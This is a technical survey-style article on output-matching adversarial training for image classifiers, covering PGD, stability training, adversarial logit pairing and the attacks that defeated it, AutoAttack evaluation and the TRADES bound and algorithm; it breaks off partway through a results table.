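# Output-matching adversarial training and what it leaves unconstrained in the hidden layers

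## Adversarial examples and the idea of matching outputs

Output-matching adversarial training is a family of methods for making a neural network's predictions stable under small input changes designed to disrupt them. During training, the network processes each example twice, once unchanged and once with such a perturbation, and the loss includes a penalty for any difference between the two predictions. Researchers developed these methods to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, and later applied the idea to speech and vision encoders and to language models.

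An adversarial example is an input x' that differs only slightly from an ordinary input x, called the clean input, but that the network gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to an image that maximised the network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. A standard illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), shows a picture of a panda that the network classifies correctly and a near-copy that it misclassifies, although the two look identical to a person.

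Adversarial examples arise partly because small changes to many inputs add up, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed for linear models. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by ε × n × m, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with n even though each value moves by only ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the sum shifts by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its contributions cancel on average.

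Whether a network resists such changes depends on the threat model, which defines the changes an attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the set of all valid inputs z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, which is a ball of radius ε around x under some distance d. Most work on images uses either the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single value, or the ℓ2 distance, the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255, which lets each value move by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A threat model also includes what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker lacks that access.

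The ball is an imperfect stand-in for the set of inputs that look the same to a person. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same as the original but usually lies far outside the ball. Robustness under one distance also carries over only partly to another.

### From input to prediction

A classifier is a chain of layers. Write h_0(x) = x for the input, and for each layer l from 1 to L let

h_l(x) = f_l(h_(l−1)(x)),

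so that every layer transforms what the layer before it produced. For l below L, the vector h_l(x) is the hidden representation of x at layer l. The last layer produces the logits z(x) = h_L(x), one score per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

For example, logits of (2.77, 1.10, 0) become the output distribution (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the distribution. Multiplying them all by ten preserves the ranking of the classes but pushes the first probability above 0.9999999, which can disable an attack.

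Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the true class y. The cross-entropy is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean inputs small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

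min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, L is the loss and E is the average over pairs of inputs and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that makes the loss on an example largest. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If the worst-case loss over S is small enough for an example, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. That guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the worst case, and nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a deep network at this scale.

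The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step of full size: x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around x.
2. Run the network on the current point and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
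4. Bring any value that has left the ball, or the valid range of the data, back to the nearest allowed value (the projection).
5. Return to the second step, and after a set number of rounds take the final point as x'.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Suppose one value in the image is 100, the random start moves it to 103, and its gradient is positive at every step. The value then rises to 105, 107, and 108, where the projection holds it. After the search, the training algorithm updates the weights on x' with the original label.

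Danskin's theorem justifies that update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, but neither condition holds for these networks. The evidence that the procedure still works is experimental. The adversarial loss fell consistently during training, and when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

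What the network learns depends on the strength of the inner search. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or above. But a network can learn to withstand only the one-step attack. At large ε, Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme form of this failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under FGSM can rise above clean accuracy while accuracy under PGD falls to nearly 0%.

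### Matching the two outputs

In standard adversarial training the clean input serves only as the centre of the ball. The loss compares the output on x' with the label, and the output on x does not appear in it. Output matching brings that second output in. Its general form is

loss = ℓ(p(x), y) + β · D(p(x), p(x')),

where ℓ is a label loss such as cross-entropy, D measures the distance between two outputs, and the weight β sets how much agreement counts against accuracy. Methods differ in their choice of D, in whether they compare probabilities or logits, in whether the label loss applies to x, to x' or to both, and in whether the inner search maximises the label loss or D itself. One widely used instance is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced.

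A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p||q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i),

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric: KL(p||q) and KL(q||p) generally differ. Cross-entropy is a special case. If the label is itself a distribution, with probability 1 on the true class and 0 elsewhere, then KL(label||q) reduces to −log q_y. Standard adversarial training therefore pulls the output on x' towards the certain distribution (1, 0, 0), and output matching pulls it towards whatever the network predicts on x.

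Take three classes, with the true class first. Let the network return (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) on the clean input and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) on the perturbed one. The cross-entropy is −log 0.80 = 0.223 on the clean input and −log 0.50 = 0.693 on the perturbed one. The divergence between the outputs is

KL(clean||perturbed) = 0.80 log(0.80/0.50) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.40) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.10) = 0.376 − 0.147 − 0.035 = 0.194 nats.

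It is 0.227 in the opposite direction. Standard adversarial training has a loss of 0.693 on this example. Output matching has a loss of 0.223 + 0.194 = 0.417 with β = 1 and 1.388 with β = 6, mostly from the disagreement. The network still ranks the true class first on x', so the prediction counts as correct when measuring accuracy, although both objectives penalise the shift.

If the network instead returns (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) on both inputs, it is confidently wrong each time, with a cross-entropy of 2.303, but the divergence is zero. A network that returned the same output for every input would also reduce the matching term to zero, so the label loss is necessary. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images can supply more data for the matching term, since it does not use labels.

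### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Every adversarial example an attack finds is a real failure, but the attack may miss others, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. With the same weights throughout, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

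Weak attacks can mislead by much more than that. Gradient masking is the condition in which a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that nonetheless exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of it. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. Adversarial training with PGD was among the two that did not rely on it. They also listed symptoms that should arouse suspicion:

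- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses;
- a larger ε does not raise the attacker's success, or an unlimited ε fails to bring it to 100%.

Masking can arise from nothing more than the scale of the logits. When p_y is extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy left it at 79.67%, which would suggest near-immunity. A broader set of attacks brought it down to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, was enough to make ordinary PGD effective again. (The network's designers had themselves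 reported 43.17%, so they had not relied on the flattering figure.)

That broader set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each defence. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth is a black-box random search that needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across 49 deterministic networks from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and in 13 cases the gap exceeded 10 percentage points. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, it gave a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

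Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, and passing it does not prove that a defence is robust. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defences. An ordinarily trained network listed there has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% under AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the 2020 paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites evaluations with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence, especially where AutoAttack shows signs of overestimating robustness.

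Defences have improved considerably since then but have not closed the gap. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 threat model, published between 2018 and 2024. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28% respectively, while the best network trained without any defence reaches 99.5% on clean images.

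Robust accuracy and the matching penalty both depend only on the last layer's output. This leaves open whether a network that returns nearly the same output on x and x' also keeps h_l(x') close to h_l(x) in earlier layers and, if it doesn't, when the difference is harmful.

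## Early output matching: stability training and logit pairing

One early form of output matching dealt with ordinary image processing rather than attackers. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, found that JPEG compression, resizing and cropping can change a network's output even when a person sees no difference. One classifier scored "fox" at 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, although the two frames looked the same.

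Their remedy, stability training, adds random noise to each image and penalises the resulting change in the output:

loss = L_0(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x')), with x' = x + η.

Here L_0 is the loss for the original task, f is the network's output, α is the weight of the matching term, and η is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel. For classification, D is −Σ_i p_i(x) log p_i(x'). This is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, although Zheng and colleagues call it the KL divergence. It equals KL(p(x)||p(x')) plus the entropy of p(x). If both outputs are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the divergence is zero but D is 0.613 nats. The matching term therefore also favours confident predictions on clean inputs.

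Stability training applies the task loss only to the clean image. When Zheng and colleagues applied that loss to noisy copies instead, the network underfitted. Its score on an image-ranking task fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 with noise of standard deviation 0.2 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1). With stability training, the score was 7,368.

On ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes), stability training barely changed accuracy on the original images (77.9%, up from 77.8%) but raised accuracy on heavily compressed copies from 61.1% to 67.9%. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues first trained the network normally, then added the matching term and updated only the final fully connected layers. The earlier layers kept their weights, so compression changed their hidden representations exactly as much as before, even though the output became more stable. Updating the whole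 network gave the same performance.

Later ImageNet results in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) also favoured stability training over data augmentation. Stability training matched or outperformed augmentation on specific transformations, and it helped more consistently with types and strengths of distortion that were absent from training.

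Stability training gave almost no protection against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented it on CIFAR-10 for their TRADES paper. The network had 94.64% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 47.04% accuracy under the same attack.

### Random neighbours and the worst neighbour

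The linear unit from the previous section shows why the two results are compatible. An attacker who chooses every sign shifts its sum by 0.96. If the signs are random instead, the shift has a standard deviation of 0.01 × (8/255) × √3072 = 0.017. Half of the attacker's shift is about 28 of these standard deviations, so training on random noise is very unlikely to encounter a shift that large.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, make a related comparison for the matching penalty itself. For a small change r, the divergence between the outputs on x and x + r is approximately

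D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. There is no linear term because D has its minimum, zero, at that point. Let λ_1 be the largest eigenvalue of H and n the number of input values. Among all changes of Euclidean length ε, the worst one has a penalty of ½ε²λ_1. The average over random directions is ½ε²(λ_1 + … + λ_n)/n.

The gap between these two quantities is large for a classifier. Ten class probabilities must sum to one, which leaves nine free values, so H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues out of 3,072. The average penalty is therefore at most 9/3,072 of the worst one, or about 0.3%. A network can have a very small penalty under random noise and still change its output sharply when the input moves in one of a few directions.

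Virtual adversarial training searches for the worst of these directions. Miyato and colleagues start from a random direction, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at x. They compute the gradient a tiny distance away along that direction, then rescale it to length ε. One round was enough in their experiments. The search needs no labels because it maximises the disagreement between two outputs, and they had proposed it for partly labelled data in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). The method was meant to lower test error, not to defend against attackers. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, its error on clean test images was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for random perturbations.

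### Adversarial logit pairing

By early 2018, adversarial training with PGD had worked on small images, but every defence tried on ImageNet still had an error of about 99% under strong multi-step attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, scaled PGD training up to ImageNet and added a matching term. For a batch of m images, the loss of adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is

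loss = J + λ · (1/m) Σ_i D(z(x_i), z(x_i')).

J is the cross-entropy on both the clean and the adversarial images, z is the vector of logits, λ is the weight of the pairing term, and D is an ℓ2 loss, which grows with the Euclidean distance between the two logit vectors. The pairing term links each adversarial image to the clean image it came from, which the label loss does not do. Kannan and colleagues expected this to give the network better internal representations, although the loss involves only the logits and the experiments measured only accuracy. They suggested pairing intermediate features as future work.

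A penalty that compares logits rather than probabilities also grows when all logits of an image shift by the same constant, even though this doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Kannan and colleagues thought this might explain why ALP consistently did better than virtual adversarial training in their tests on MNIST. Another possible reason they gave was that the gradients of the KL divergence can become very small.

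ALP finds x' by attacking the label loss, not by maximising the disagreement that the pairing term penalises. The two searches can choose different points. Suppose the network returns (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) on the clean input, with the true class first, and two perturbed inputs are available:

- One gives (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). Its label loss is 1.204 and its divergence from the clean output is 0.031.
- The other gives (0.85, 0.10, 0.05). Its label loss is 0.163 and its divergence is 0.539.

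A search on the label loss picks the first input, where the outputs nearly agree already. A search for disagreement picks the second.

For ImageNet, the search was even narrower because Kannan and colleagues trained with targeted attacks, which choose one wrong class and look for a perturbation that makes the network predict it. They followed Athalye and colleagues, who had recommended targeted attacks for evaluating ImageNet classifiers because confusing two similar dog breeds is not a meaningful failure.

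Kannan and colleagues claimed a large improvement. With perturbations limited to 16/255 and at most 10 attack steps, ALP had 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box targeted attacks. The same network with adversarial training alone had 3.9%, and the best earlier defence had 1.5%. A second architecture trained with ALP reached 30.2%. Accuracy on clean images was 72%. They cautioned that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might do better.

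### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues also paired the logits of two randomly chosen clean images to test how much the pairing term contributed without adversarial examples. Most such pairs contain images from different classes, so their outputs should differ, yet clean logit pairing gave high accuracy under attack. They suspected that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, and tested this by penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. Both variants also added Gaussian noise to the training images.

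Neither variant needs an attack during training, whereas adversarial training with k attack steps takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training. On MNIST, logit squeezing had 86.4% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing had 39.1%, compared with 44.4%. If these figures had been right, the two variants would have given most of the benefit of adversarial training with little extra computation. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) had the same aim in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, which presented logit squeezing as a way to imitate the effect of adversarial training on the logits.

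Small logits are weak evidence of robustness, however. Suppose a two-class network has logits (2, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x', so that the attack succeeds. The distance between the two vectors is 2.24. Dividing all logits by ten reduces the distance to 0.224, but the network still misclassifies x'. Robustness depends on the size of the change relative to the lead of the correct class, and a penalty on the logits can shrink both together. The label loss resists this shrinkage, but only on the training inputs.

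### Stronger attacks on logit pairing

Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a residual network that ALP's designers had released. They kept the original threat model (white-box access, a limit of 16/255 and targeted attacks). Their main change was to run the attack for more steps. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the designers' own evaluation code already reduced accuracy significantly, and the final attack ran until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

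The network then classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6%. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images, moving each image along the sign of its gradient and along a random direction. Around some images, the ALP network's loss surface was bumpier than an ordinarily trained network's, with a depression close to the original input that PGD needed more steps to cross. But at the full limit of 16/255, both networks had close to 0% accuracy. The bumpy surface had slowed the attack without preventing it, which is a form of gradient masking.

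The 0.6% does not apply directly to the network that produced the 27.9%. The designers accepted the result for the released network but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures they had published came from other, unreleased models. According to *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), the released network was also trained with the label loss only on clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended applying it to both clean and adversarial images.

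Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained a range of networks themselves, with and without each kind of pairing. They tried many combinations of step size and step count for PGD, then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starting points per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. An image counted as correctly classified only if every attempt failed. The results below are accuracies on 1,000 test images, with perturbation limits of 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. "Half adversarial" means half of the training images were adversarial examples.

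| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, label loss on clean images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
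| Fully adversarial | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully adversarial with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The two variants that needed less compute lost nearly all of their apparent robustness. Their loss surfaces contained many local maxima, where PGD stopped before reaching an adversarial example. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a loss above 2.30. On a ten-class problem, a loss above that value guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one.

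Mosbach and colleagues also used SPSA, which avoids the network's gradients and estimates the slope from loss values at nearby points. From a single starting point, it reduced the accuracy of the logit squeezing model on MNIST only to 54.1%. SPSA still climbs the same loss surface as gradient-based attacks, so it can stop at the same local maxima. Attacks with larger steps and many restarts showed that the model was less robust than the SPSA result suggested.

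ALP itself fared better, but its advantage over adversarial training was small and inconsistent. It raised accuracy by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10 in the half-adversarial setting, but lowered it by 2.3 and 0.3 points in the fully adversarial setting. With 1,000 test images, an MNIST accuracy near 89% has a standard error of about one point, so the 1.7-point gain could be due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the gains came from real robustness or from a loss surface that even their strongest attack could not fully search.

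On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they tested another network that the designers had released. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under a 10-step attack to 10.0% under an attack with 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts. When they trained networks from scratch on targeted adversarial examples alone, ALP raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. ALP raised robust accuracy more in the half-adversarial setting, from 9.4% to 13.5%.

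### The assumptions behind the pairing loss

Logit pairing relied on the training attack to find inputs close to the worst case in the perturbation ball. Ten steps of PGD on ImageNet did not reliably find them, and testing with equally short attacks hid the failure. Engstrom and colleagues also objected that the training attack was targeted. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one wrong class instead of raising the loss for the true class, so it does not approximate the worst case in the min-max problem. A defence that withstands only targeted attacks is also weaker than one that withstands any attack.

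The experiments on Tiny ImageNet partly support this objection. In the half-adversarial setting without ALP, Mosbach and colleagues measured 17.9% robust accuracy after untargeted training and 9.4% after targeted training. With fully adversarial training, the untargeted model had lower robust accuracy than the targeted one, 12.5% against 16.3%, but it had also lost most of its clean accuracy, scoring 19.6% against the targeted model's 41.2%.

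A further assumption was that a small logit gap at the attacked input implies a small gap throughout the ball. Write the gap as g(δ) = ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖, and let δ̂ be the perturbation that the training attack returns. Then

g(δ̂) ≤ max over δ in S of g(δ).

The pairing term reduces the left side, but matching over the whole ball requires a small right side. Reducing a lower bound on a quantity need not reduce the quantity. The gap at another perturbation δ is close to g(δ̂) only if the logits change slowly between the two points:

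g(δ) ≤ g(δ̂) + K · ‖δ − δ̂‖,

where K is the fastest rate at which the logits change anywhere in the ball. The loss does not limit K. A network can lower its penalty by flattening its output over the entire ball, or by developing bumps that stop the training attack at a harmless point. Both give the same small loss.

A better search makes the bumps harder to exploit during training, which is one reason adversarial training held up better than the variants that use less compute. TRADES also changed what the search maximizes, from the label loss to the disagreement between the outputs, but *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines a similar problem with that method.

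## TRADES: accuracy on clean inputs plus agreement under perturbation

TRADES is an output-matching method that trains a network to classify clean inputs correctly and to keep its output stable throughout the perturbation ball. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a formula that splits robust error into two parts.

### Natural error and boundary error

The derivation starts with two classes. The label y is −1 or +1, the network returns a single score f(x), and the sign of the score is the prediction. The product f(x)y is therefore positive when the prediction is correct. Zhang and colleagues work with three error rates:

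- The natural error, R_nat, is the probability that the network misclassifies the clean input.
- The robust error, R_rob, is the probability that the ball around the clean input contains at least one point that the network assigns to the wrong class.
- The boundary error, R_bdy, is the probability that the network classifies the clean input correctly but the ball also contains a point on the other side of the decision boundary.

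They are related by

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy.

This is an exact identity. Every clean input lies in its own ball, so each natural error is also a robust error. The remaining robust errors are inputs the network classifies correctly until an attacker moves them across the boundary.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so its natural error is 12.70% and its measured boundary error is 40.26%. About three quarters of its robust errors are therefore boundary errors. The true share may be higher, since PGD can miss adversarial examples.

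Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, in stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. The Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class, makes no natural errors. But every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move a positive input at 0.13 to 0.09, where the classifier predicts the negative class. A classifier that always predicts the positive class is wrong on half of the inputs, but no perturbation changes its prediction.

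| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The example depends on perturbations that change the true label. The correct label at 0.09 is negative, so the Bayes classifier is right there, and its answer counts as an error only because the attack began at a positive input. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that image perturbations are usually too small for people to notice. People classify both the original and perturbed images correctly, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. The paper also reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised clean error by less as the training set grew, which suggests that the trade-off could disappear with unlimited data.

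Their own explanation is that a finite training set leaves much of the model undetermined. Take a linear model with three weights, whose true values are 1, 0 and some number c. A single training point (0, 0, 1) determines only the third weight, and the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm sets the other two to 0. Adding the correctly labelled point (1, 1, 0) forces the first two weights to sum to 1, so the smallest-norm solution sets each to 0.5. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the inputs have more than three times as much variance along the second coordinate as along the first, adding this correctly labelled point increases the model's overall error.

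### The bound on robust error

Gradient descent cannot minimise these error rates directly, because each input counts as either 0 or 1 and small changes to the weights usually leave that count unchanged. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss φ, a smoother function that is large when f(x)y is negative. One example is the logistic loss, φ(a) = log2(1 + exp(−a)), which is two-class cross-entropy in bits.

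A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever one class is more probable than the other, every score that favours the less probable class has a strictly higher expected loss than the best possible score. Minimising the loss then leads to the more probable class. For an input whose label is positive 70% of the time, the lowest expected logistic loss is 0.881 bits, reached at a positive score, while any score of zero or below gives at least 1 bit. Choosing the negative class therefore adds at least 0.119 bits to the expected loss and raises the error from 30% to 70%.

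The function ψ gives the smallest excess surrogate loss that can accompany a given excess error. For the logistic loss, ψ(0.40) = 0.119, so an excess error of 0.40 comes with an excess surrogate loss of at least 0.119. The inverse, ψ⁻¹, converts a measured excess surrogate loss into an upper bound on the excess error. For the hinge loss, max(1 − a, 0), ψ(θ) = θ, so the bound equals the excess surrogate loss.

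Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues applies to any classification-calibrated φ that is never negative and has φ(0) ≥ 1. For every score function f, every data distribution and every λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[max over X' in the ball of φ(f(X')f(X)/λ)].

Here R*_nat is the lowest natural error any classifier can reach, R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and R*_φ is the lowest possible value of that average.

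The first term on the right limits the excess natural error, and the second limits the boundary error. If the ball contains a point X' whose score has the opposite sign to f(X), then f(X')f(X) is negative, so a decreasing loss φ such as the logistic is at least φ(0), which is at least 1. Each boundary error therefore adds at least 1 to the quantity being averaged.

A companion theorem gives a matching lower bound. For losses that approach zero as their argument grows, some combination of distribution, score function and λ brings the two sides of the upper bound arbitrarily close together. No tighter bound of this form can hold for all distributions, although this one may be loose on a particular dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested the upper bound by training a network with the hinge loss to distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 3. Robust accuracy was above 99.3%, and the estimated difference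 between the two sides was between 0.0059 and 0.0068. Both sides are close to zero on such an easy task, so the small difference is little evidence that the bound is tight on harder problems.

### From the bound to the training loss

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues train with

loss = L(p(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x' in the ball of L(p(x), p(x')),

where L is the cross-entropy and p is the output distribution. The factor 1/λ is the weight β from the general form of output matching. This loss departs from the theorem in several ways:

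- The theorem covers two classes and a single score. Zhang and colleagues describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic. They also move λ from inside the surrogate loss to outside it.
- The theorem concerns averages over the whole data distribution, while training uses a finite sample. They left the finite-sample analysis to future research.
- The training loss omits ψ⁻¹, and Zhang and colleagues rely on λ to reflect its effect approximately. The omission can matter: in the example above, ψ⁻¹ would turn an excess loss of 0.119 into an error limit of 0.40.
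- PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the computed loss may be too small to limit the robust error.

Common implementations also replace the cross-entropy between the two outputs with the KL divergence, which is the form Teymourian and colleagues describe. As with stability training, the cross-entropy exceeds the KL divergence by the entropy of the clean output. That entropy does not depend on x', so the same x' maximizes both, and only the weight updates differ.

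In the three-class example from the first section, the label loss is 0.223 and the KL divergence is 0.194, so the total loss at a weight of 6 is 0.223 + 6 × 0.194 = 1.39. The version in the original paper uses the cross-entropy between the outputs, which is 0.194 + 0.613 = 0.807, so its total loss is 0.223 + 6 × 0.807 = 5.07. If the outputs agreed perfectly, the KL version would fall to 0.22, but the cross-entropy version would fall only to 3.90.

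The choice also affects the connection with the theorem. Suppose a two-class network returns (0.51, 0.49) on x and (0.49, 0.51) on x'. The prediction changes, which makes x a boundary error, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 bits. The cross-entropy between the outputs is slightly more than 1 bit. With two classes, the cross-entropy is at least 1 bit whenever the prediction changes, so its average cannot fall below the boundary error. The KL divergence has no such minimum, so a small KL penalty rules out a changed prediction only if one class has a clear lead in the clean output.

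### The training algorithm

For each batch, TRADES performs these steps:

1. Compute the network's output p(x) on every clean image.
2. Start the search at x' = x + 0.001 · n, where n is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel value.
3. Run PGD from that point for a set number of steps, with the disagreement between p(x) and p(x') as the quantity to maximise.
4. Update the weights to reduce the label loss on x plus the weighted disagreement between p(x) and p(x').

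The noise is necessary because the disagreement has zero gradient at x, so a search that started there would never move. Virtual adversarial training uses a random start for the same reason. Standard PGD doesn't have this problem because the label loss usually has a non-zero gradient at the clean image.

A tiny initial displacement is enough, since PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation limit of 0.031, a step size of 0.007 and 10 steps. The initial noise has a standard deviation of about 3% of the limit, but the first step moves each value by 23% of it. Ten steps cover 0.070, enough to cross the full width of the ball (0.062).

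TRADES applies the label loss only to the clean image x, so the perturbed image affects the weights only through the difference between the model's predictions on the two images. This holds even when the prediction on x is wrong.

### Results in 2019

Zhang and colleagues first measured the effect of the weight with ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies, which equals the measured boundary error.

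| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78 points |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33 points |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15 points |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08 points |

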